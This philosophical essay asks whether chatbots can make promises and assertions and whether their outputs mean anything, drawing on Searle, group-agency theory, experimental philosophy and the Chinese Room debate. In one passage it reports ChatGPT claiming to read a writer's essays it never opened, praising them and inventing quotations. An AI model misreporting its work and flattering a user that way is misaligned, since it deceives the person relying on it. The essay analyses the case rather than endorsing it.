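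The chatbot itself could owe her the message only if it were the debtor, and being a debtor is more like holding an office. Searle notes that a promise still binds someone who is asleep. But it can guide his actions only because he can recognise it when he wakes.

If a chatbot stores a note to message a customer, and a later run of the model reads the note and sends the message, this superficially resembles keeping a promise. But a kitchen timer also goes off when someone has set it, and nobody thinks it is keeping its word. It would be more impressive if the shop told the system to send fewer messages that day, and the system replied that it had already told one customer to expect one. The system would then be treating the note as a reason that can compete with other reasons. A timer can't do that, though Searle would not accept it as recognising an obligation unless the system was conscious.

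Assertion has a different requirement. An asserter must be able to defend and withdraw claims, which Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots can largely do. A community can test for these abilities, as it tests drivers. It would not be absurd to "license" a chatbot to make claims about parcels if it had access to the tracking records and corrected itself reliably. But a licence doesn't supply a missing ability. If an asserter must be capable of belief, and chatbots are not, then licensing them would not enable them to make assertions.

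Some utterances also depend on the speaker's position. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) gives the example of "I sentence you to ten years", whose force depends on who says it, with what authority, to whom and with what consequences. A community could give a machine a judge's authority, and people might then go to prison because of the sentences it passed. It would be hard to deny that those sentences counted. Cases like this best support the argument from acceptance because the consequences fall on someone other than the machine. Promises support it less well because their main consequence is that the speaker has to do something.

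Searle would have had another reason to resist the comparison with money. He holds that a tribe could have language without money, but not money without language, so the rights and duties involved in making statements and promises exist before anyone creates a currency. Statements are therefore more basic than banknotes and companies. This doesn't quite rule out the argument, since people who already have a language could use it to declare that a machine's outputs are statements. Whether any of this requires minds is a separate dispute.

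### Companies as speakers

The comparison with companies is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss. We expect a company, unlike a banknote, to keep its promises, and we blame it if it doesn't. A company has no brain, so the sceptic can't say that a promiser must have a brain of its own.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that "the company promised" is often not just shorthand for what some people in the company did. In a version of their argument, a shop has three directors, who agree that it should promise next-day delivery if and only if it has enough vans and enough drivers.

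| | Enough vans? | Enough drivers? | Promise next-day delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, a shop that followed the majority on every question would hold that it had enough vans and drivers, that this was all it needed, and that it should not make the promise. To be consistent, the shop must sometimes depart from what most of its directors think. For example, the directors might vote only on the vans and the drivers, and use the results to decide whether to make the promise. The shop would then promise next-day delivery, although two of its three directors would have refused.

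List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right. By their definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on them. They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about its options, and controls which one it takes. Neither set of conditions mentions biology. An AI agent that can check the tracking records, has a goal of keeping customers informed, and can send messages seems at least a candidate for meeting the conditions for agency. It is much less clear whether it meets the conditions for responsibility, for instance whether it can judge what it ought to do or only produce sentences about it.

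A company, however, acts through people. The directors vote, an employee sends the letter, and if the delivery doesn't arrive, managers can feel embarrassed and shareholders lose money. When the company recognises that it owes somebody a delivery, some of the people in it recognise this too. Searle likewise says that what really exists is a group of people in legal relationships to one another. In his view, when a status has no physical bearer, its powers go directly to the people involved. In blindfold chess, for example, there is no wooden queen, but a player who still has her queen can make moves that she otherwise could not.

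The people around a chatbot are the shop's staff and the developer's. If they do all the recognising, the promise looks like theirs. Companies show that a promiser doesn't need a single mind of its own, but not that there could be promises with no minds involved, because until recently no company could operate without people. A better test would be a company whose directors and staff had all been replaced by AI agents. It might still have a bank account and a legal duty to pay its creditors, but if nobody in it could understand that it owed them anything, many of us would hesitate to say that it had made them a promise.

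### Rules that people have a reason to follow

In Searle's theory, acceptance creates obligations, but Searle says less about why people keep accepting them. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala begin with this question in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (2015), where they describe institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium", rules that each person has a reason to follow as long as the others do.

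Suppose two couriers, A and B, share a loading bay with room for one van. In the table, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does.

| | B waits | B drives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **A drives in** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each does best by driving in while the other waits, but if both drive in, they block each other. If they can't coordinate, the only stable pattern that treats them equally is for each to drive in at random half the time, which earns each an average of 1. But they could use the date, with A driving in on odd dates, B on even dates, and each waiting on the other's days. Each then averages 1.5, and neither can gain by breaking the rule, since driving in on the wrong day gets 0 instead of 1, and waiting on the right day gets 1 instead of 2.

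Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because a shared signal coordinates the players' actions. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) show that each player in such an equilibrium follows a regulative rule of the form "if X then do Y", here "If the date is odd, drive in." They argue that adding a new term to rules like this can give us Searle's constitutive rules. For example, an odd date could count as giving A "right of way", and whoever has right of way drives in. The term is convenient, especially if it comes up in many rules, but the couriers did the same things before they had it.

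On this account, whether a chatbot can promise becomes a more practical question. The customer might follow the rule "If the chatbot says that it will message you, plan your day around it." The shop might follow the rule "If the chatbot says that it will message a customer, make sure that a message goes out." The customer has a reason to follow her rule if messages usually arrive, and the shop has a reason to follow its rule if it would otherwise lose customers. "The chatbot promised" would then be a handy way of referring to both rules, and people could use it without first settling whether the chatbot understands anything.

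But the customer and the shop are the only players here. The chatbot's message serves the same purpose as the date does for the couriers, and nobody thinks a calendar owes the couriers anything. To be a player, the chatbot would need options and something to gain or lose by choosing among them. Its developer's training may have made false answers less likely, which has some of the effects of an incentive, but the customer can't make the chatbot worse off that afternoon by shopping elsewhere.

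Incentives may also not be the right thing to look at. If B drives in on an odd date, the numbers in the table explain why we can call him foolish, but not why A will say that B *wronged* him. Hodgson (2015) makes a related criticism in *On defining institutions*. He accepts many of Hindriks and Guala's insights but thinks it is a mistake to define institutions by behavioural outcomes, such as equilibria. For chatbots, we may not need to choose between these approaches. The practice of accepting chatbot promises would probably collapse if neither side had any reason to follow the rules, whatever people had declared. But even if both sides had such reasons, we would still need to ask who had been wronged, and by whom, when no message came.

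### What people say about machines that lie

Whether people already accept machines as speakers is partly an empirical question. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer 2021) reports an influential early experiment on lying. On a common view, to lie is to assert something one believes to be false, so the experiment is also relevant to assertion. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks.

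Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks for the manager, Mary, who Ken thinks is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. Ken says that she is not in the hotel. Some participants were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. In half of the stories Mary really was in her office, and in the other half she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happened to be true.

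When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a man or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the man had lied and 64% that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In every version, about three-quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though significantly more said this of the man when the statement was accidentally true. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the man on a seven-point scale.

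The experiment's story told participants what the robot thought and knew, and described it as able to make its own decisions. Participants did not have to judge whether a machine could have such states, which is what philosophers disagree about. So the experiment shows that people are willing to use the word "lie" for a machine that a story describes as having a mind. It is weaker evidence that they would say the same of the shop's chatbot. Kneer calls for replications with other scenarios and methods, and mentions a study in which people were willing to call a machine's painting art but not to say that the machine wanted to paint.

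How people judge a machine's deception also depends on what it deceives them about. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a study in which 498 people each read one of three stories. In one, a robot lied about the outside world; in another, it concealed an ability or internal state; and in the third, it appeared to have an ability or state that it lacked. Participants found concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. *Robots that lie* (Gillham, 2024) explains that the researchers wanted to know how norms that sometimes allow people to lie out of kindness apply to robots. A chatbot with no memory that writes "I'll remember to message you" seems to fit the third story.

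More recent work suggests that people don't simply transfer their standards for humans to machines. HERA's *NIHAI* summarises a European project, led by Kneer, on what people expect from conversations with AI. In a 2025 paper from the project, Kneer and Viehoff found that when fairness conflicted with overall benefit, participants were more likely to want the fair choice from an AI system than from a human. In another, Kneer, Loi and Christen found that how much people trusted an AI system, compared with an equally capable human expert, depended on the domain. The project's studies most relevant to the customer's case, on which norms of assertion people apply to chatbots, were still in preparation when HERA published the summary.

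People's views about chatbots are also fairly easy to influence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 470 people watched one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them, including having intentions and remembering things. It is hard to treat these attributions as a community's considered decision about who can promise, since a company could change them with its advertising. They also raise the problem of the fake dollars, because people may accept a chatbot's word only while they have false beliefs about it.

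### Holding a machine to its word

People can call Ken a liar in a survey without having to act on it. Holding someone to his word involves actions such as demanding an explanation, trusting him less next time, insisting on the message he promised, or releasing him from the promise. Searle's theory suggests that we should look at this kind of behaviour, because a status gives people reasons to act even when doing so is inconvenient. Searle also requires people to accept a status together, whereas a survey adds up individuals' separate answers.

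What people say about a chatbot's promises may not match how they act. Someone might tick "yes" beside "The chatbot promised" and, when no message came, complain only to the shop. Someone else might insist that machines can't promise anything but cancel her afternoon plans because a chatbot told her to expect a delivery. Searle says that status functions tend to work best when people are unaware of them, so we shouldn't expect a questionnaire to detect them all. But people can rely on a chatbot without treating it as a promiser.

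An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could have a shop's chatbot tell some customers "You'll probably get a message" and others "I promise to message you", have a clerk tell two other groups the same, and then send nothing. If people accept the chatbot as a promiser, the promise should make them more indignant than the forecast does, and the difference should be about as large as it is with the clerk. Whom they complained to would matter just as much. Kneer's results don't show this because he asked participants to rate only Ken's blame, not that of the hotel or the robot's maker.

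Companies' behaviour suggests there is no settled agreement yet that a machine's words count. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), Google argued in a German case that its AI should not be compared to things that are responsible for their outputs. Character Technologies, facing a US lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, argued that its chatbot's outputs were protected as free speech, and by the institute's account the court rejected this because chatbots don't produce speech. This account of the rulings is secondhand, and being speech in constitutional law is not the same as being an assertion. But while money works because a shopkeeper who accepts a banknote in the morning can't refuse to recognise it as money in the afternoon, companies can still present a chatbot to customers as something that tells them things and then deny in court that it does.

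## Do a chatbot's sentences mean anything?

A community could hardly accept a chatbot's "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" as a claim if the words meant nothing. Although most customers would find it strange to ask whether the words mean anything, the philosophers who deny that chatbot outputs are meaningful start from an influential view of where meaning comes from.

### The argument from intention

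In the 1957 account that Searle drew on, Grice holds that a speaker means something only if he intends the hearer to recognise his intention to affect her, and intends this recognition to be part of her reason for responding. Suppose a clerk wants a customer to believe that her parcel has left. If he leaves the signed dispatch slip on the counter for her to see, she learns that the parcel has left, but he has not *meant* that it has, because the slip would convince her even if she thought he had forgotten it there. If he instead points to her name on a list and then to the door, she learns something only because she recognises that he is trying to tell her something.

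Grice described what speakers mean, but he hoped to explain the meanings of words and sentences in the same terms, according to Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Later philosophers gave intentions an even larger role. For example, "racket" in "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" could be the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which word the speaker has used.

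Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on this tradition to argue that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless because the necessary intentions are missing. If they are right, the outputs can't be assertions either, since they express no claim.

To show that meaning requires intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sports, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention settles what "bat" means here.

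They think the point extends to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and something has to connect the speaker to one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious or sophisticated. Roughly, it is enough that Sita says "bat" because she is thinking of a flying mammal.

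Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack such intentions because of how they work. Software breaks text into fragments and gives each a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the piece of equipment. Similar models can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in the numbers that could indicate to a model that it is processing language. They also note that developers train the models to predict fragments, not to tell anyone anything.

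The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. The word enters the model as the same number each time, but the model then computes a representation of it that depends on the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić explain that training pushes "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" towards one representation, and "racket" near "din" and "banging" towards another. They cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained senses of words in this way. A model can therefore treat the two senses of "racket" differently, but this doesn't show that it intends to talk about noise. Whether it does depends partly on what intentions are.

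Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why outputs seem meaningful and why people learn things from them. They compare an output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. A passer-by may automatically read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call what she finds "ersatz meaning". If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bat" to mean the animal because we are more likely to learn something that way. So the usefulness of chatbots does not refute the argument. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has likewise proposed that talking with chatbots involves make-believe.

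### Can a meaningless string be false?

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She asked how it would know which were best, and it answered that it would read them as an editor would. When she sent a link to one, it called the piece stunning. She asked whether it was really reading them, and ChatGPT insisted that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that it said had stayed with it. The lines were not in her essay, and ChatGPT had not opened any of the essays.

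Stone and Stojnić argue from the errors in this conversation that ChatGPT's output has meaning. We want to call the output false, but only something with a meaning can be false. When we call the quotations "hallucinated", the usual term for plausible material that a model has made up, we are complaining that the output misdescribes Guinzburg's essay, so we are taking it to describe the essay. The charge of flattery also depends on what the words mean. If the output were meaningless, it would make no claims, so we couldn't say that ChatGPT claimed too much about itself.

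Sceptics can still complain that a chatbot's output is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". Someone who finds "Snow is green" in an ant's trail can say "Well, that's false" without supposing that the ant has said anything about snow. The argument from error therefore shows that we must interpret outputs to criticise them, but not that they have a meaning apart from our interpretation.

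Stone and Stojnić reply that this way of talking would soon have us calling human meaning an illusion too. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. They think that the nurse can rightly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, and that it would be bizarre to call the text's meaning an illusion.

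This example is less decisive than they suggest. The doctor did intend those words to mean something, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye can agree that the text was meaningful and say that it was about a school test. The doctor might well protest, "I wasn't talking about the patient." The nurse is clearly not to blame, but that may be because the nurse interpreted the text reasonably, and a reasonable interpretation can still be wrong.

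### Words without intentions

Stone and Stojnić present the whole dispute as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who want to revise our concepts of mind and language to fit machines, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as for chatbots.

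Stone and Stojnić begin with what makes a sound or a string a particular word. In standard psychological models, a speaker's concept activates several entries in a mental store of words, and the most active entry shapes what she says. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". She has then said the word "bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word she uttered depends on which entry the process selected. The entry belongs to a particular word because of a chain of learning that goes back to whoever coined that word. So "racket" the noise, which began as an imitation of a sound, is a different word from "racket" the equipment, which comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand.

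They argue that a language model meets this requirement because it acquires its words from text that people wrote and selects among them when it generates a reply. Wind that blows sand into the shape of "Spain" does not meet it, because the wind has not selected a word that it acquired from anyone.

Stone and Stojnić say that once a word has been produced, it has its conventional meaning, even if the speaker never intended to use that word. Suppose a quiz contestant is trying to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue makes her say "rats". She has said something false and loses the point, even if everyone realises that it was a slip.

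Words such as "it" and "her" refer to different things in different contexts, and many philosophers think that the speaker's intention fixes what they refer to. Stone and Stojnić offer a counterexample from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find this wrong and take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would make sense if it were about her. If the speaker's intention fixed the reference, readers could take "her" to mean Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English connects "her" with the person in the matching position in the first clause.

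One might object that linguistic conventions exist only among people who intentionally coordinate, which a chatbot perhaps can't do. Stone and Stojnić answer that a chatbot need not take part in the conventions, as long as its designers have made it conform to them. A chess program doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess, but we are still entitled to interpret its output as moves.

The slips of the tongue don't obviously show that a speaker's words would have a meaning if she had intended nothing at all. The contestant intended to speak English and to say something about animals, and only one word went wrong. Stone and Stojnić can reply that their explanation of why she said "rats" mentions only the entry she selected and its history, so it doesn't depend on her other intentions. Their explanation also covers Sita, who said something false because she selected the word for the animal.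 Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example therefore doesn't favour their own theory over Stone and Stojnić's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that the right thought lead to the word, so the two sides are closer than they first appear, but they still disagree about whether there has to be a thought.

Ambiguous sentences are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was responding to what he did, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did. The rules determine who "him" is once we know how the clauses are connected. With a person, it is natural to think that the connection depends on what she was trying to say. With a chatbot, something in its processing would have to determine the connection, and Stone and Stojnić accept that their broader approach needs further work before it covers everything chatbots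 write.

The chess analogy helps explain meaning but is of little help in explaining commitment. The rules of chess determine what a move does, whatever the program understands. A bad move puts the program in a worse position without obliging it to explain the move to its opponent.

### Where names get their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also appeal to the history of words, but draw more cautious conclusions. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which states that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The text is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. According to externalists such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "Peano" in Luke's text refers to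 Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that nobody could work out what symbols stand for from their shapes. They reply that the strings also have a history, since people wrote "Peano" in the model's training text to refer to Peano, and that this may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him. Like Luke, the model can't inspect this history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved their case, because Luke belongs to a linguistic community and they leave open whether a model does.

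Kripke held that a causal chain is not enough, and that someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this requirement as an objection, and so does Ostertag (2025) in *Language Models and Externalism*. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the objection and reply that the intention must be very slight, since young children refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. They consider it an open question whether models can have such an intention.

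Ostertag also argues that history alone doesn't explain reference even for people. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. But whenever people were in contact with water, they were also in contact with the oxygen in it, so the word's history leads back to oxygen just as much. His conclusion is narrower than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because he argues only that this quick route to reference fails and leaves open whether another could succeed.

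The oxygen problem mainly concerns how a word first gets its reference. People's thoughts may have had to single out H₂O for "water" to refer to it, but Luke did not have to repeat that work to use "Peano", and a model might not have to repeat it to use "water". It is harder to say whether one can borrow a reference without intending to. Koch defends a Kripkean account on which models can use names with their usual reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can still have meaning and truth-value.

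Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise another difficulty for a causal theory that Cappelen and Dever proposed. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one code for the name, and a famous boxer may be the main source of what it has learned about it. Yet if the shop's chatbot writes "Muhammad's parcel has left", it is presumably not referring to the boxer, because the name came from a customer's order. A causal theory can allow for this if reference depends on where the name came from on that occasion as well as on the training text.

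### Libraries and librarians

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether a language model is more like a library, which contains information but has no beliefs, or a librarian, who can tell you something that isn't in any of the books. They call the view that models are like libraries "bibliotechnism".

If a faulty photocopier accidentally copies a page of a Shakespeare biography, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, because it depends on what the biographer wrote. But chatbots also write new sentences, which aren't copies of anything.

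Lederman and Mahowald explain how new sentences could have derivative meaning by comparing simpler machines. One copies single words at random from a body of text. Each word has a meaning, but if the machine produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it does so by chance, and they judge that the string as a whole means nothing. Another machine takes a sentence from a person and replaces the name in it. If it produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original.

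Lederman and Mahowald think modern language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A sentence can be grammatical without being intelligible, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a model's new sentences can inherit both their words and their intelligibility from human writing.

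Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. A community could use the same sentences as English but give them wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would learn the same numbers and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier in that community would also produce the same copies as ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. The copies would mean what the originals meant in the local language. Lederman and Mahowald can say that the model's outputs would also get their meaning from the local language.

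New names are more of a problem for the library view, as Lederman and Mahowald argue. They asked GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. This is plausibly Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him, which would make it more like a librarian. Lederman and Mahowald count this as evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the view that to have intentions is to behave in ways that intentions explain well.

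Stone and Stojnić think that the name can refer to Robespierre without any such intention. Suppose a friend plays the same game and gives the same description, but is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre. This seems plausible for the description, which fits Robespierre whatever the friend had in mind, but it is less clear for the name. If you guessed "Robespierre", your friend could reply, "No, Marion Starlight is Barras," and then discover that they had got Barras's life wrong.

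### A true sentence that nobody asserts

The case that chatbots produce meaningful sentences seems to me stronger than the case against, mainly because their words, unlike the ant's trail, come from human language. But its defenders limit their claims. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Stone and Stojnić likewise say that a chatbot can output a meaningful sentence without asserting, saying or meaning what the sentence says.

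The shop's message "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" is true if the parcel left that morning, whoever or whatever wrote it. Its other message, "I'll message you", is harder to interpret without a speaker, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. If the chatbot isn't a speaker, "I" might refer to the shop or to nobody, and we would have to settle which before we could say what the sentence predicts.

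The sentence about the warehouse could be meaningful without anyone asserting it, like the microphone tester's "It's raining". If an engineer tests the chatbot overnight on invented orders, and one reply happens to be true of a real order, neither the engineer nor the shop has claimed that the real order has left. Whether the chatbot has claimed it depends on what assertion requires besides a meaningful sentence.

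## Must meaning begin in a living brain or a society?

People gave "parcel" its meaning long before chatbots existed, so even if a chatbot's sentences mean something, their meaning may depend entirely on ours. But our meaning has to come from somewhere too. A clerk's sentence is about a parcel because he uses it to express a thought about a parcel, and it would be odd if his thought needed someone else to interpret it before it was about anything. Some philosophers think meaning ultimately comes from the living brain, while others think it comes from a community whose members hold one another to norms. A chatbot might therefore lack meaning of its own because it is not alive, or because it has no proper place in a society.

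### Real, borrowed and metaphorical aboutness

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Despite the name, it has no special connection with intending, since a belief about a parcel has it as much as an intention to send one does. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle distinguishes "intrinsic", or original, intentionality from two things that people confuse with it. His desire for a cold beer has intrinsic intentionality because it is about beer regardless of how anyone else interprets it. A map of California also represents something, but only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Finally, a pharmacology journal describes the digestive tract as a "highly intelligent organ" with a decision-making ability. Searle accepts this as a metaphor. The gut behaves *as if* it made decisions, but its "decisions" aren't about anything.

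Under this division, "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" belongs with the map. If the customer says that the chatbot *thinks* her parcel has left, Searle would read her remark the way he reads the journal's description of the gut.

Searle argues that without the distinction everything would have a mind, since even a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth. But we can doubt that the distinction is sharp without crediting stones with desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, Searle's best-known opponent, thinks we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do. It doesn't help with a stone, because we can already predict the fall completely from the law of falling bodies. It helps a great deal with a chess program, whose next move we can often guess by asking what would protect its queen.

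### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with some Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out when others come in. People outside call what they send in "questions" and what he hands out "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

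Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. But he meant the argument to cover every program. Schank's group wrote their rules by hand, while a modern language model learns its numbers from text. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because Searle could do the model's arithmetic on paper if he had the numbers and an enormous amount of time.

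The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's own summary from 1984, which in plainer words is:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they deal with symbols only by their form.
2. Human minds have contents, which means that their states are about things.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

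The story of the room supports the third premise. Several critics attack an earlier step in the argument by pointing out that a running computer is more than a formal object. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. The parody shows that a running program may have properties that a program on a shelf lacks. But it weakens Searle's position less than it seems to, because he holds that the ingredients matter, and a cook who follows the recipe with sand will not get a cake.

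Other critics distrust the intuition that nothing in the room understands. A person waving a magnet produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light. The psychologist Steven Pinker, following Paul and Patricia Churchland, points out that it would be wrong to infer from this that light is not made of such waves, because the hand is too slow. Similarly, a man shuffling paper may be too slow for us to recognise what he is doing as understanding.

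### The whole room and the robot

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and his scratch paper, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and walk out of the room. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle also finds it incredible that the combination of a man who doesn't understand Chinese and some "bits of paper" could understand it.

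Dennett complained in The New York Review of Books that this misunderstands the reply, because nobody claims that the paper gives the man any new powers. Memorising the rules doesn't obviously help Searle either. He assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. But the philosopher Jack Copeland notes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that something in a cricketer's brain may solve equations that the cricketer couldn't solve or even read.

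David Cole points out that if someone passes "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" into the room in Chinese, the answer won't give Searle's height or his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone with different memories and opinions, created by the running program. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is therefore little evidence about whether such a person exists. This reply, called the virtual mind reply, weakens Searle's argument but gives us no reason to believe the other person exists, since a room without understanding was also supposed to give fluent answers.

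In the robot reply, the computer has a body, with a camera to see through and limbs to act with. Searle observes that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this, and all the symbols are still meaningless to him.

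This matters for the shop because its chatbot can look up the tracking records. When a warehouse worker scans the parcel, an entry appears that the chatbot can use. Searle would say that the entry is one more string of symbols. Externalists, who think that content depends on causal connections with the world, need not accept this as an objection. On their theories, a state can be about parcels because parcels cause it in the right way, even if nothing in the system knows about the connection. It would then not matter that the man inside the robot is unaware of it.

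### What Searle allows a machine

Searle thinks that neurobiological processes cause consciousness, which programs lack. He considers consciousness in humans and some animals to be as biological as digestion or photosynthesis. He also holds that a state has original intentionality only if it could, at least in principle, be conscious. His position is known as biological naturalism, and it does not claim that only living things can think, though people often read it that way.

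He says that machines can think, because brains are machines that do. A manufactured machine could think too if it duplicated the relevant causes. It might not even need neurons, since Martians could have minds although their brains were "made of different stuff". Whether other materials can produce thought is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. A thinking thing may also run a program, as he believes brains do under some description. He denies only that running the right program could be enough to make something think. Anything that thinks must have causal powers equal to a brain's in the relevant respect.

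Searle argues that simulating a brain would not be enough for understanding. He imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, matching each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct Chinese, but Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand it. He compares this to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. However, a simulated addition does seem to give us a sum, so he needs a reason to think that meaning resembles rain more than arithmetic.

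His position also has a gap. He says that experiments must settle which materials have the right powers, yet he is sure that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff. Since he doesn't say which powers of the brain matter, it is hard to see how he could know this, or how anyone could test a new material.

His view also has the odd consequence that the chips, not the model, would determine whether the shop's chatbot means anything. If the shop moved the model to a data centre with different hardware, the chatbot could gain or lose understanding while every message stayed the same. Searle would accept this. He agrees that it would be reasonable, even irresistible, to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like us and we knew nothing else about it. But he thinks we should stop once we learn that a program accounts for its behaviour.

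### Dennett's robot

Searle assumes that human thoughts, unlike maps, don't derive their intentionality (their being about things) from anything else. Dennett denies this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to protect your capsule until then. You can't foresee every danger, so the robot has to find its own energy, plan ahead and perhaps bargain with other robots. On Searle's view, whatever the robot "wants" is derived from your wish to survive. But natural selection shaped human bodies and brains because they helped pass on genes, much as you shaped the robot to preserve you. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

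One objection is that you had a purpose when you built the robot, whereas natural selection has none. A map gets its content from people who already have thoughts, so if evolution has none, we can't have derived ours from it. This is a good objection to the word "derived", but it may help Dennett's larger case, because it means that thoughts about things can arise from a process that isn't about anything. A machine's origin in a factory would then not be enough to show that its states have only borrowed content, even though the factory's owners had purposes.

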